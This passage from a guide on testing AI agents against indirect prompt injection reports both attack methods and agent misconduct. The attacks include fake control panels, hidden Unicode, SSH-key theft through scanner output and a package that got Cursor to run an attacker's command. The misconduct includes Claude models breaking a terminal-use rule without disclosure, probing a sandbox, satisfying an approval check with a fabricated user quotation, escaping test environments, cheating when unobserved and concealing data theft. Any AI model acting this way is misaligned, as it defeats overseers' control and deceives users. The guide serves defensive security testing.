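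PIPETTE looked for repeated strategies rather than repeated wording, because RL-Hammer had already shown that its program could satisfy a rule against repetition by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A language model described how each text redirected the agent, leaving out details specific to the task, and an algorithm reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. One strategy is to pretend that the user's task is finished and then issue a new one. Another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

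The researchers then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each collection's strategies explained attacks from a different source. The score should rise if a collection keeps gaining useful strategies as it grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine stages.

This method doesn't produce a count of duplicates, partly because one text can combine several strategies. The full headline of Zorz's article suggests that a tester may be finding the same injection "thousands of times", but nobody measured that number. A language model also assigns the scores, and the researchers haven't checked them against human judgements.

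PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for successes that use new strategies. Its collection scored about 0.6, and training on it gave the lowest worst-case success rate in all four settings. This fits the explanation that variety matters, but PIPETTE also collected the most texts (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), so variety was not the only difference.

### What 464 people found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models.

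At three minutes per attempt, one copy of an agent would need to run continuously for about a year and a half to make that many attempts. The 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each. In the four-hour budget, one copy can make 50 attempts and eight copies can make 400. At the competition's average success rate of 3.2%, 50 attempts would yield one or two successes, and 400 would yield about 13. Against Opus 4.5, 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of yielding no successes.

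The competition's figures exclude exact repeats of a text against the same model in the same scenario, but a text that differed by one letter counted as new. Dziemian and colleagues knew that some participants had used one strategy repeatedly, but saw no clear way to correct for it.

They used language models to label the strategies in the attempts, an average of about four per attempt, and sort them into 27 types. The most successful type, which plants fake reasoning for the agent to adopt, worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it. The least successful, emotional manipulation, worked in 1.6%. The average across the types was 3.4%. At these rates, a tester who tried each type once would have about a 40% chance of seeing no success. A tester would need 87 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success from a type that works at the average rate. Doing this for all 27 types would take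 about 2,350 attempts, nearly six times what eight copies can make in the budget.

A single attack template can work on many models and in many scenarios. The researchers found 63 successful texts with only small differences between them, which together worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. Each text contained a fake control panel and a claim that the agent was inside a simulation. Four other groups of near-identical texts each worked in at least three scenarios. In four of the five groups, all the texts came from one person. Counting every successful text as a separate finding would count the simulation template 63 times.

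Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar pattern in 1,433 winning attacks from another competition. Texts that faked a manager's approval to an expenses agent had much in common with texts that made a supply agent order 50 times too much stock.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, almost never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who replays attacks collected from weak models may therefore see hundreds fail against a strong model and learn little about it. It makes more sense to start with attacks that have worked on a strong model. However, participants could adapt their successful attacks to other models, which may make transfer look easier than it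 is.

### From the kinds seen to the kinds missed

Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. They can estimate this from the number of species they caught only once or twice. In his 2018 article *STADS*, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed using the same method in software testing. He focused mainly on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and each behaviour it triggers, such as running a particular branch of the code, corresponds to a species.

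Suppose a tester has 12 successful attacks on an agent and sorts them into six kinds. Four kinds appear once, one appears twice, and one appears six times.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next success will be of a new kind. If *n* is the number of successes and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the estimate is

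*f*₁ / *n* = 4/12 ≈ 33%

To see why, we can set aside each of the 12 successes in turn and compare it with the other 11. Four of the 12 differ in kind from all the others, because their kinds appeared only once. The estimate is rough because there are so few successes. A common approximation gives a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the true chance could be close to zero or well over half.

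The 33% applies to the next success, not the next attempt. If the 12 successes took 400 attempts, the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of attack is about 4/400, or 1%, so the tester should expect to need about 100 more attempts to find one. That would take five hours with one copy of the agent, or just under 40 minutes with eight.

The Chao1 estimate, developed by the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of kinds, including those not yet seen. It also uses *f*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Suppose a kind turns up λ times on average in a test of this length. Under the usual model for random counts, the chance of missing it is e^(−λ), the chance of seeing it once is λe^(−λ), and the chance of seeing it twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all the kinds and applying a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows that the expected number of missed kinds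 is at least the square of the expected *f*₁ divided by twice the expected *f*₂. Substituting the observed counts gives

6 + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 6 + 16/2 = 14

This version tends to be too high when the counts are small, and it fails completely if *f*₂ is zero. A corrected version gives

6 + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)) = 6 + 12/4 = 9

So the tester has probably missed at least three kinds. Because the formula comes from an inequality, nine is best read as an estimate of the minimum number of kinds, and the gap between nine and 14 shows how uncertain that estimate is.

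Both estimates also depend on what the tester counts as a kind of attack. The list that AutoPI uses has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, so the same attacks could give three different totals. Dziemian and colleagues merged nearly 1,000 groups of strategies into 27. The tester should choose the categories before looking at the results, because merging two kinds afterwards can change the estimates considerably.

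### When the estimates mislead

Ecologists' estimates rely on sampling that doesn't change in response to what they catch, but a tester with little time will usually pursue whatever has already worked. The table uses the corrected version of Chao1 to show how this and other choices would affect the example.

| What the tester does | Successes | Kinds seen | Chance that the next success is new | Estimated total kinds |
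|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 6 | 33% | 9 |
| Merges two kinds that each appeared once | 12 | 5 | 17% | about 5 |
| Reuses the commonest kind for 24 more successes | 36 | 6 | 11% | 9 |
| Switches to a new kind after every success | 12 | 12 | 100% | 78 |

In the third row, the chance of a new kind falls from 33% to 11%, although the tester hasn't tried anything new. The 11% is correct if the tester keeps working in the same way, but a different attacker might find a new kind immediately. The estimated total doesn't change, because the extra successes don't affect *f*₁ or *f*₂.

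Deliberately varying the attacks causes the opposite error. If the tester drops each kind of attack as soon as it works, every kind found appears only once, which raises the formulas' estimate of how many remain. AutoPI works partly this way, because it goes through a list of techniques and normally stops at the first success in each scenario. Its results show which techniques can work, but they aren't a random sample from which to estimate how many others exist.

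The competition had the first problem on a large scale. For several models, the number of successes began to rise faster after a few thousand attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because participants were reusing an effective strategy they had just discovered. Overall, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, but that doesn't show whether participants were still finding new kinds of attack.

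A tester who wants to use these estimates could set aside some attempts, choose their scenarios and starting texts at random, and apply the formulas only to those attempts. Reruns to confirm a success should not count as further successes. But at a 3.2% success rate, even 200 such attempts would give only about six successes, too few for a precise estimate.

If no attack succeeds, the tester has no information from which to estimate how many kinds of successful attack exist. Good–Turing becomes zero divided by zero, and the corrected Chao1 gives a total of zero kinds, which is not evidence that none exist. The tester is left with only the upper bound on the success rate.

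### Recording what the agent does

Failed attempts become more useful if the tester records the agent's behaviour as well as the final result. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, including Böhme, 2026) applies this idea to agents.

Many fuzzers keep an input and modify it further if it makes the program run a new branch of code. This works poorly for agents, because an agent can do very different things while the code around it runs the same way. VeriGrey instead records the sequence of tools the agent uses, such as a file reader followed by a web browser. If an attack fails but produces a new sequence, VeriGrey keeps the attack text and tries variations on it. It tries more variations if the text led the agent to use a new tool or to use two tools in a new order.

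In one test, a user asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to repair a bug and run a security scan. The attacker controlled the scanner and planted instructions in its output. One of the attacker's goals was to steal the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Twice the agent accepted the instructions but failed to carry them out. Each attempt used a new command, and eventually one worked. A tester who recorded only success or failure might not have noticed that the early attempts were getting close.

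VeriGrey achieved nine of ten attacker goals against Gemini CLI, compared with six for a simpler fuzzer that ignored the agent's actions. Each had 50 attempts per group of five goals. But the tests involved only one user task, and VeriGrey had another advantage because it wrote each planted text to make the attacker's goal look like a necessary step in that task.

A larger experiment by Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of each feature separately. They tested agents on 97 simulated user tasks, with up to 100 attempts per task. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, the full system achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals on average. Without information about tool use, it achieved 59.6%, and the figure for the hardest goals fell from 43.3% to 21.6%. Removing the link to the user's task had a larger effect, reducing the overall figure to 44.0%.

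Some of the benefit from tool information may not come from coverage. VeriGrey also shows the sequence to the language model that writes the next text, which makes the attack adaptive. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from that feedback and how much came from keeping texts that produced new behaviour.

In a short assessment, recording how far each attack got is most useful when no attack succeeds. Suppose one agent ignores the planted text in all 50 attempts, while another ignores it in 47 and opens the attacker's link in the other three, then stops. The upper bound on the rate of completed attacks is 5.8% for both agents, but the tester can investigate the second one further by starting from the three attempts in which it opened the link.

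The tester can also apply Good–Turing to behaviours instead of successes. If 15 of the 50 attempts each produced a sequence of actions that no other attempt did, the chance that the next attempt will produce a new sequence is about 30%. A first successful attack would normally involve a new sequence, but so would many harmless runs, so the 30% is not an estimate of the attack success rate.

This approach needs some adjusting for computer-use agents, which do much of their work by clicking and typing. If the tester records the exact position of every click, almost every attempt will look new. It's more useful to record broader events, such as opening a terminal, visiting a website that the task doesn't require, or sending a message. The tester also needs some ordinary runs for comparison, since an agent's actions vary even without an attack.

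Broad categories can miss attacks that change only the details. If the user asks the agent to send an email and a planted instruction changes the recipient, the agent opens the same program and sends the same number of messages as it would have without the attack. Recording the recipient would reveal the attack, but recording every such detail would again make nearly every attempt look different.

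## When the test itself gives the wrong answer

If the tester plants the marker.txt comment on a copy of the forum, runs the agent and finds no marker.txt on the desktop afterwards, the agent may have resisted. But it may also have missed the comment, tried to create the file and failed, or saved it in a folder that the script doesn't check. The results would look the same in every case. As Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

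These errors can be very large. In September, Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an unnamed benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. The agents work through five tools instead of a screen, which let them read email, send email, read files, write files and query a database. Shaw found several faults, each of which had produced a believable number, and then built a corrected version.

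### The planted text never arrives

In the forum example, the agent might find installation steps on the software maker's website and never open the thread. Or it might open the thread but stop scrolling before it reaches the attacker's comment.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts attempts in which the agent never encountered the planted text separately from those in which it resisted the attack. In one setting, all 20 attacks on a Claude Haiku model failed, but the agent encountered the text in only 11 of them. The upper bound on the attack success rate when the agent reads the text is therefore 24%, not the 14% obtained by counting all 20 attempts.

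In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the software inserted an attack text only if a description field matched one of four exact phrases. The descriptions for 39 of the 43 texts (91%) didn't match, so the software silently dropped those texts. It still ran those scenarios and counted them as attacks.

When a test drops attack texts, the agent normally looks safer than it is, because a missing text can't hijack it. Here the effect was less clear, because the default content shown instead also contained a crude planted instruction. Agents saw that one text dozens of times instead of 43 different ones, so a model vulnerable to it would have looked less safe than it was.

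A test that delivers attacks only as plain text can also miss a weakness. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source framework for building agents. They delivered each attack both as plain text and in a format such as an email or a spreadsheet, from which software extracted the text. Attacks using hidden Unicode characters failed in all 455 attempts as plain text but succeeded in 116 of 455 (25.5%) when delivered in a file.

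*BrowseSafe++* similarly warns that converting a web page from one view to another can remove or alter the planted text. For a computer-use agent, the most important conversion is usually the screenshot. Text hidden in a page's code won't appear in a screenshot, but it could still reach an agent that also reads the code. The tester therefore has to check what the model received, not just what is on the page.

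### The agent could not have done it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on web agents partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but that the agents often couldn't finish what the attacker wanted, which the paper called "security by incompetence". Current models are far more capable, but the problem remains for small, cheap models and for awkward tasks. If attacks rarely succeed because the agent is incompetent, they may succeed more often when the model is upgraded.

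Shaw screened each model with ten trivial tasks that required a tool. One small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of issuing commands. Attacks that need a tool would fail against it as well, so Shaw describes its security as unmeasurable rather than good.

An earlier report had made the opposite mistake with another small model, Gemma 4 12B, by concluding that it couldn't use tools. Gemma completed all ten of Shaw's tasks. The original benchmark's tasks had required files and records that weren't in its shared test environment, and its scoring counted the resulting errors as the model's failures.

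The same fault made safeguards look more disruptive than they were. When a legitimate task failed because a file was missing, the benchmark counted it as blocked by a safeguard. Even agents with no safeguard had a high rate of "blocked" tasks, which should have alerted someone to the error.

### The scorer credits the wrong action

The benchmark's scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever it did with that tool. For example, a user might ask the agent to look up vendors in a database, while a planted instruction tells it to copy out the vendors' bank details. Both tasks require a database query, so an agent that ignored the attacker and did only what the user asked could still count as hijacked.

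Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attempts in two ways. When the scorer checked only the tool's name, it counted 56 attacks as successful (21.7%). When it also checked the arguments, meaning details such as an email's recipient, it counted three (1.2%). The other 53 were false alarms, and the scoring method accounts for the whole difference between the two rates.

An even larger correction involved Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The original benchmark reported a 62.8% attack success rate against it, but in Shaw's version none of the 43 attacks succeeded. The model opened the content containing the planted text in 41 of those attempts and completed the user's part of the task 72% of the time, so failure to see the text or do the tasks doesn't explain the result.

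This comparison is less clean than the first because Shaw changed the delivered attacks as well as the scorer, so some of the original successes may have been real. The 0% also doesn't show that the model is safe. After 43 failed attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is 6.7%, and Shaw points out that the attacks were fixed texts with subtle, multi-step instructions. A cruder text might work better.

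An audit of one benchmark can't show how common these faults are, although Shaw calls the benchmark representative. The faults were hard to spot because the benchmark kept only percentages and no record of what the agents did.

A scorer can also be too strict. A script that looks for marker.txt on the desktop will miss a copy in the Documents folder. Definitions of hijacking also differ. An agent that created marker.txt and told the user about it would count as hijacked under Liao and colleagues' rule, but usually not under the stricter rule from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Either definition is reasonable if the tester says which one applies.

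### The environment changes between attempts

If the tester forgets to delete marker.txt after one attempt succeeds, every later attempt will look successful too. Leftovers can also hide a weakness. If the software is still installed from an earlier attempt, the agent may notice that it has nothing to do and never open the forum.

Restoring the machine before each attempt prevents both problems, but it can't control anything outside the machine. Kara, Faisal and Nath point out in *WAREX* that benchmark websites behave the same way every time, while real ones have network faults, server errors and changes to their pages. If a site goes down halfway through a session, the remaining attacks will all fail, and the agent will look more resistant than it is.

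### Two judges and 14,560 attempts

Even when a test runs correctly, someone has to decide what counts as a success. Ying and colleagues tested an August 2026 version of DeepSeek Harness running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They combined 16 kinds of content, two formats, 35 attacker goals and 13 ways of writing the attack into 14,560 attempts. Tools for actions such as sending email or transferring money were dummies that only recorded what the agent tried to do.

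Two judges scored every attempt. One was a program with fixed rules that checked whether the agent had used the right tool with the right details. The other was a language model that read the full record.

| Judge | Attack fully succeeded | Agent partly complied | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 819 (5.6%) | 298 (2.0%) | 1,117 |
| Language model | 772 (5.3%) | 1,060 (7.3%) | 1,832 |

The judges disagreed more than their totals for full success suggest. On attacks with deliberately obscured wording, the rule-based judge counted about 152 full successes and the language model about 100. That gap of 52 is larger than the overall gap of 47, so the language model must have counted slightly more successes on the other attacks. Ying and colleagues think the rules sometimes matched a tool call or a key phrase when the agent hadn't achieved the attacker's goal.

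The extra cases that the language model marked as partial included agents that quoted the attacker's target phrase, filled in only some of the details an action needed, or changed their plans without finishing the attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) would exclude some of these, because it told its language-model judge that planted text must influence the agent's actions or decisions, and that noticing, quoting or reasoning about the text is not enough. Its judge still reported a higher average success rate than its rule-based checks, 19.6% compared with 15.4%.

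The mix of goals matters at least as much as the judge. Three of the 35 goals in the DeepSeek Harness test only required the agent to output a particular phrase. The language model counted 35.7% of attempts at those goals as full successes, but only 2.5% of attempts at goals that required an action. The three phrase goals made up less than a tenth of all attempts but more than half of the full successes it counted. The 2.5% rate is more relevant to a client worried about stolen files, because stealing files requires an action.

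At these rates, a tester who makes 50 attempts would see about three full successes with either judge, plus one partial case with one judge or four with the other. The reported success rate could be about 6%, 8% or 13%, depending on the judge and on whether partial cases count. The tester should therefore write down the rule for counting successes before the first attempt. A simple rule is to identify full successes with a script and count an attempt as "partial" if the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal without reaching it. An attempt in which the agent quotes the comment to warn the user belongs in neither category.

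Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the two verdicts separate and using the language model to choose records for a person to review. This is easier in a short assessment, because a person can read four borderline records in a few minutes. A large study with 400 attempts might have about 30, which could take an hour. If a record is still unclear after a few minutes, the tester can leave it as partial and describe what the agent did, so the client can judge it.

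### When the agent suspects a test

A forum with three posts and an instruction to create marker.txt may not look realistic. *WARP* (Li, Chew and colleagues) examined 4,608 records from six leading models on four benchmarks that test how models handle planted instructions. When asked what the records were for, the models classified more than half of those from each benchmark as tests. The question itself might arouse suspicion, but on three of the four benchmarks, models also mentioned being tested without being asked.

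Measurements also exist for newer models, though not from injection tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that interpret a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a specific choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much treating the situation as a test changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

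Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about resistance to planted instructions. On the DoomArena benchmark, attacks ordinarily succeeded 22.3% of the time. Explicitly telling the agent that it was being evaluated reduced that rate by 10.9 percentage points, while a neutral statement of the same length did not reduce it. This suggests that a test that looks like a test can understate the risk. However, a sparse forum page is a weaker cue than an explicit statement, so it may have a smaller effect.

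Li and colleagues also built a benchmark meant to look more realistic, on which 80.7% of attacks succeeded. They designed it to be more challenging too, so the higher rate doesn't show how much the realism contributed.

Evidence about other kinds of behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line about a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative.

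*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models handling warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its performance in opposite directions. An agent that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore do badly for reasons that have little to do with its ordinary behaviour.

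A tester can't correct for any of this with a standard adjustment, and measuring it would take up nearly all of the four-hour budget. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on DoomArena, the tester would need about 184 attempts with the statement and 184 without it, and eight copies can make only 400 attempts in that time.

It is easier to make the test look ordinary. The copied forum can have old threads and believable usernames, and the harmless file can have a name like setup-notes.txt. The tester can then search the transcripts for remarks about being tested and report how many there were. The tester should also tell the client if the agent resisted mainly in the attempts where it made such remarks.

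### Checks that fit into an hour

These times are illustrative. They assume one copy of the agent, three minutes per run, and the six places and five user tasks from the four-hour budget.

| Check | Work | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Inspect the record of one attack at each of the six places | 6 |
| Task without an attack | Run the five user tasks, plus one direct request for the file | 18 |
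| Known-vulnerable control | Attack a weaker model twice | 6 |
| Final system state | Try the scoring script with and without the file | 5 |
| Transcripts | Read ten | 20 |

To confirm that the planted text reached the model, the tester looks for it in the screenshots the model received. Shaw's software won't start a test if the place for the planted text doesn't exist, if the user's task never requires the agent to read that place, or if the attacker's goal requires a tool the agent doesn't have.

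Runs without an attack show whether the agent can do the user's tasks and whether the scorer raises false alarms. In *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent read harmless pages in 120 such runs and never contacted the attacker's address, so contact during an attack was good evidence that the attack had worked. Five attack-free runs are much weaker evidence, but they have about a two-in-three chance of exposing a scorer that raises a false alarm one time in five. In the sixth run, the user asks for marker.txt directly, which shows whether the agent can create the file and whether the script detects it.

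The known-vulnerable control is a weaker model that the tester attacks in the same set-up. *Silent Egress* used Qwen2.5 7B, which followed planted text in at least 96.7% of attempts in its simplest tests. If attacks on a model that vulnerable failed twice in a row, the set-up would almost certainly be at fault. But that agent read pages as text, so someone testing a desktop agent needs a weak model that can use a screen, and should find one before the session. Telling a strong model to follow notices on the page may not make it vulnerable enough, since Saban's attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed even when it had instructions like that.

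The tester should inspect the final state of the machine before resetting it, as Nguyen and colleagues do. To check that the script works, the tester can create marker.txt by hand, run the script, delete the file and run the script again. The tester shouldn't rely on the agent's own report instead. When Shaw attacked GPT-5.6 Terra, the one attack that worked without safeguards sent data to the attacker, and the agent told the user only that the task was done.

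The ten transcripts should include any successes, then failures from as many different places as possible. The tester should compare what the agent wrote with the actions it took, because skimming can mislead. peralice skimmed attempts that an automated grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was wrong, because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations didn't match the ones in the code.

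## How to run a short assessment and word its result

The tester should first check what a hijacked agent could reach, without running the model. Some things can be learned faster and with more certainty this way than by attacking the agent, because an attack takes minutes and may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's resistance. These checks also show which attacks are worth the time.

### What a hijacked agent could reach

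NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, written by researchers who had attacked AI coding tools, recommends an approach called "assume prompt injection". The tester assumes that an attacker already controls everything the model outputs, then works out what damage could follow. These agents typically act with the signed-in user's permissions, so unless something else limits them, the attacker could do anything that user could.

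To find the limits, the tester signs in to the agent's machine with the agent's own account and tries things by hand.

| What to check | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Lists every account the browser is logged in to, and whether it can read, send, pay or delete |
| Files | Opens a harmless test file outside the agent's work folder, then looks for shared drives and saved passwords |
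| Network | Contacts a web address that the tester owns and the agent has no reason to visit |
| Confirmations | Performs each action that should need approval, and sees whether anything stops it |

If the action goes through, only the model's judgement and instructions can stop an attacker, but if the machine blocks it, software is enforcing the limit.

The difference between telling an agent not to do something and blocking it in software matters even without an attacker. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 before release, Anthropic found a case in which the model had been told not to fetch web pages with terminal commands. When its permitted tool couldn't open a page, the model decided that the rule would be absurd if it applied there, used a terminal command and didn't tell the user. In another case, an earlier version of the model tried to search the web from inside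 a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), using a trick similar to one that had worked for another model elsewhere. The request failed because this sandbox didn't have the same flaw. Such cases were rare, at fewer than one in 10,000 monitored replies.

Software can require approval without checking who gave it, so confirmations need a closer look. Anthropic describes a check that required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, which Claude Fable 5.1 satisfied with a quotation the user had never written. A computer-use agent also controls the mouse, so it may be able to click an approval button that appears on its own screen. The tester should find out whether approval comes from somewhere the agent can't type or click, such as the user's phone.

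Classifiers are software, but they can misclassify an attack, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past them. In September, classifiers on incoming text reduced the success rate of Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. A tester should attack a classifier along with the model and not list it as an enforced limit.

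### Why these findings are firmer, and what they leave open

A block on unapproved web addresses works the same way whatever text persuaded the agent to visit one, so a finding that the block works doesn't depend on the tester's skill as an attacker and still holds if the model changes. One request refused by the block is also much stronger evidence than one failed attempt to persuade the agent, although the tester should try several ways of reaching an unapproved address.

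NVIDIA's attacks show how much the wording can matter when no such block exists. The researchers posted a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, asking readers to run a command that secretly gave the attacker control of their machine. The coding agent Cursor warned the user and refused. The researchers then hid the same command in a software package and proposed adding the package to the project. When a user asked Cursor to review the proposal, it installed the package and ran the command. A tester who had tried only the problem report would have recorded Cursor as resistant.

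A list of approved addresses might have limited the damage from both, depending on which addresses it included. The attackers kept their code on GitHub, so a list that allowed all of GitHub would have let the agent download it. The list would still have blocked the code from connecting back to the attacker's machine, unless that machine was also at an approved address. The tester should therefore ask which approved sites strangers can write to, and whether the agent could use any approved site to send data out.

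An enforced limit can also have a flaw that nobody knows about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in July through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and entered real organisations' systems. The testers had not intended this, which is a good reason to spend two minutes trying to reach the internet instead of trusting the network diagram.

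Direct checks also can't show how often an attack would succeed, or what an attacker could do within the agent's legitimate permissions. For example, an agent that needs to send email could be tricked into sending the wrong email. The tester still has to attack the agent to test for that kind of damage.

### Forty scenarios, ten attempts each

The four-hour budget allowed 400 attempts with eight copies of the agent, and the client had 240 scenarios. Direct checks may shorten that list. For example, if software blocks every unapproved program, the client could drop the goal of installing one, which would remove 60 scenarios. The figures below are based on all 240 scenarios.

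One reasonable plan is to make ten attempts at each of 40 scenarios. At ten minutes of preparation each, 40 scenarios would take under seven hours to set up, which the client can do before the session, while all 240 would take 40 hours. Ten attempts also leave room to revise a text that fails, and Xiong and colleagues' adaptive attacker needed only about three attempts on average in the scenarios it broke. If the tester had only fixed texts and every scenario were ready to run, it would be better to try all 240 once, for the reasons given earlier about spreading attempts.

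Each copy works on its own scenario and makes ten attempts in half an hour, so eight copies can finish five batches of eight scenarios in the 150 minutes. Nobody can read eight records and write eight new texts every three minutes, so a language model has to do the revising, which leaves the tester free to read records. If the model is slow, the tester will have to drop a few scenarios. The schedule below is one way to arrange the four hours, with the validation checks described in the previous section running on several copies at once.

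| Minutes | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–25 | Direct checks of accounts, files, network and confirmations |
| 25–45 | Validation checks |
| 45–195 | 400 attempts, while the tester reads records |
| 195–215 | Confirming successes |
| 215–240 | Writing the report |

The tester must still choose which 40 scenarios to use. Suppose the client considers 24 of the 240 severe because a successful attack would lose money or confidential files. Suppose also that one of them has a weakness that each attempt has a 20% chance of exposing. Ten attempts at that scenario would have an 89% chance of finding the weakness, but only if the tester includes the scenario in the 40.

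| Choice of 40 scenarios | Severe ones included, of 24 | Chance of finding the weakness | Upper bound on the share that would break, if nothing breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 4 on average | 15% | 7.2% of all 240 |
| The 40 most severe | 24 | 89% | None for the other 200 |
| The 24 severe ones, and 16 at random from the rest | 24 | 89% | 17% of the other 216 |

Only a random choice of scenarios supports an estimate for those the tester didn't try, although it is a poor way to find this weakness. A tester who picks scenarios by severity learns nothing certain about the remaining 200, which might be safer or just less interesting.

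For most clients the mixed plan looks best. It covers everything on the severe list and gives up only the 16 next most severe scenarios in return for a rough limit on the rest. A client who needs a single rate for the whole list should have every scenario chosen at random. Either way, the tester should write down the selection before the first attempt, so that nobody can swap out an awkward scenario later.

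Pulse Security's rule is to start with flaws that are harmful and easy to find. For an agent, this would mean starting with places where anyone can post without an account, combined with actions that no software blocks.

### When an attack works

When an attack succeeds, the tester should stop attacking that scenario and save the planted text, the screenshots and the final state of the machine. If the attack stole a file or sent money, even in a test account, the tester should tell the client's contact immediately.

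The tester then runs exactly the same text ten more times, each on a fresh copy, which takes six minutes with eight copies running at once. If the text works in four of those runs, the report should give the rate as 4 in 10, not 5 in 11. The tester chose this text because it had already worked once, so counting that first success would inflate the rate.

The original success still counts even if all ten reruns fail. A text that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and the upper bound on the success rate after ten failures is 26%. The tester should check the record for a scoring error and, if there is none, report one success that ten reruns did not reproduce.

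Stopping at the first success doesn't affect the scenario success rate, but it distorts the attempt success rate. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario and never in another. The tester makes about two attempts in the first scenario and ten in the second. That gives one success in 12 attempts, or 8%, although the average rate across the two scenarios is 25%. A tester who wants to report an attempt rate has to make all ten attempts in every scenario.

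If the agent fails four severe scenarios in the first half-hour, the client already knows that it isn't ready, and the tester can do more good by abandoning the plan and working out what the four failures have in common. But a client who asked for a failure rate needs the whole random sample, however bad the early results look.

### Wording a clean result

Suppose the tester drew all 40 scenarios at random and all 400 attempts failed. The formula derived earlier, applied to the pooled attempts, gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the success rate per attempt. Counting each scenario once instead gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the share of scenarios that would break within ten attempts, or about 17 of the 240.

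A vendor will prefer to quote the smaller number, 0.75%, but that is an upper bound on the average success rate across only the 40 scenarios tested. It doesn't carry over to all 240, because results cluster by scenario. In the worst case, attacks would succeed every time in 7.2% of the scenarios and never in the others. The average success rate per attempt across the 240 would then also be 7.2%, and the tester would still have a 5% chance of seeing all 400 attempts fail. If the clustering were as strong as it appeared to be for Claude Opus 4.6, the 400 attempts would count as about 90 independent ones, and the bound would be around 3.3%.

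The 7.2% depends on random selection. If the tester chose the scenarios by severity, the report should leave it out.

This statement would be justified:

> On 1 December, the tester drew 40 scenarios at random from an agreed list of 240 and made ten attempts at each, using a language model to revise the planted text after every failure. None of the 400 attempts created the test file or sent the test document. At 95% confidence, the average success rate in the 40 scenarios was at most 0.75% per attempt, and this attacker would succeed within ten attempts in at most 7.2% of the 240 scenarios. A more skilled attacker might do better. The 240 scenarios did not include calendar invitations or PDF attachments. Software prevents the agent from opening websites outside the approved list, but only the agent's instructions tell it not to email people outside the company. These results apply only to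 the configuration in the appendix.

This one overclaims:

> Security experts launched 400 attacks and our agent blocked every one. It is more than 99% secure against prompt injection.

"Blocked" suggests that a safeguard stepped in, when the agent may have just ignored the text. "More than 99% secure" describes the agent as a whole, but the test only put an upper limit on one attacker's success rate per attempt. A success rate of 0.75% is compatible with the result, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. "Prompt injection" also covers attacks through calendar invitations, which nobody tested.

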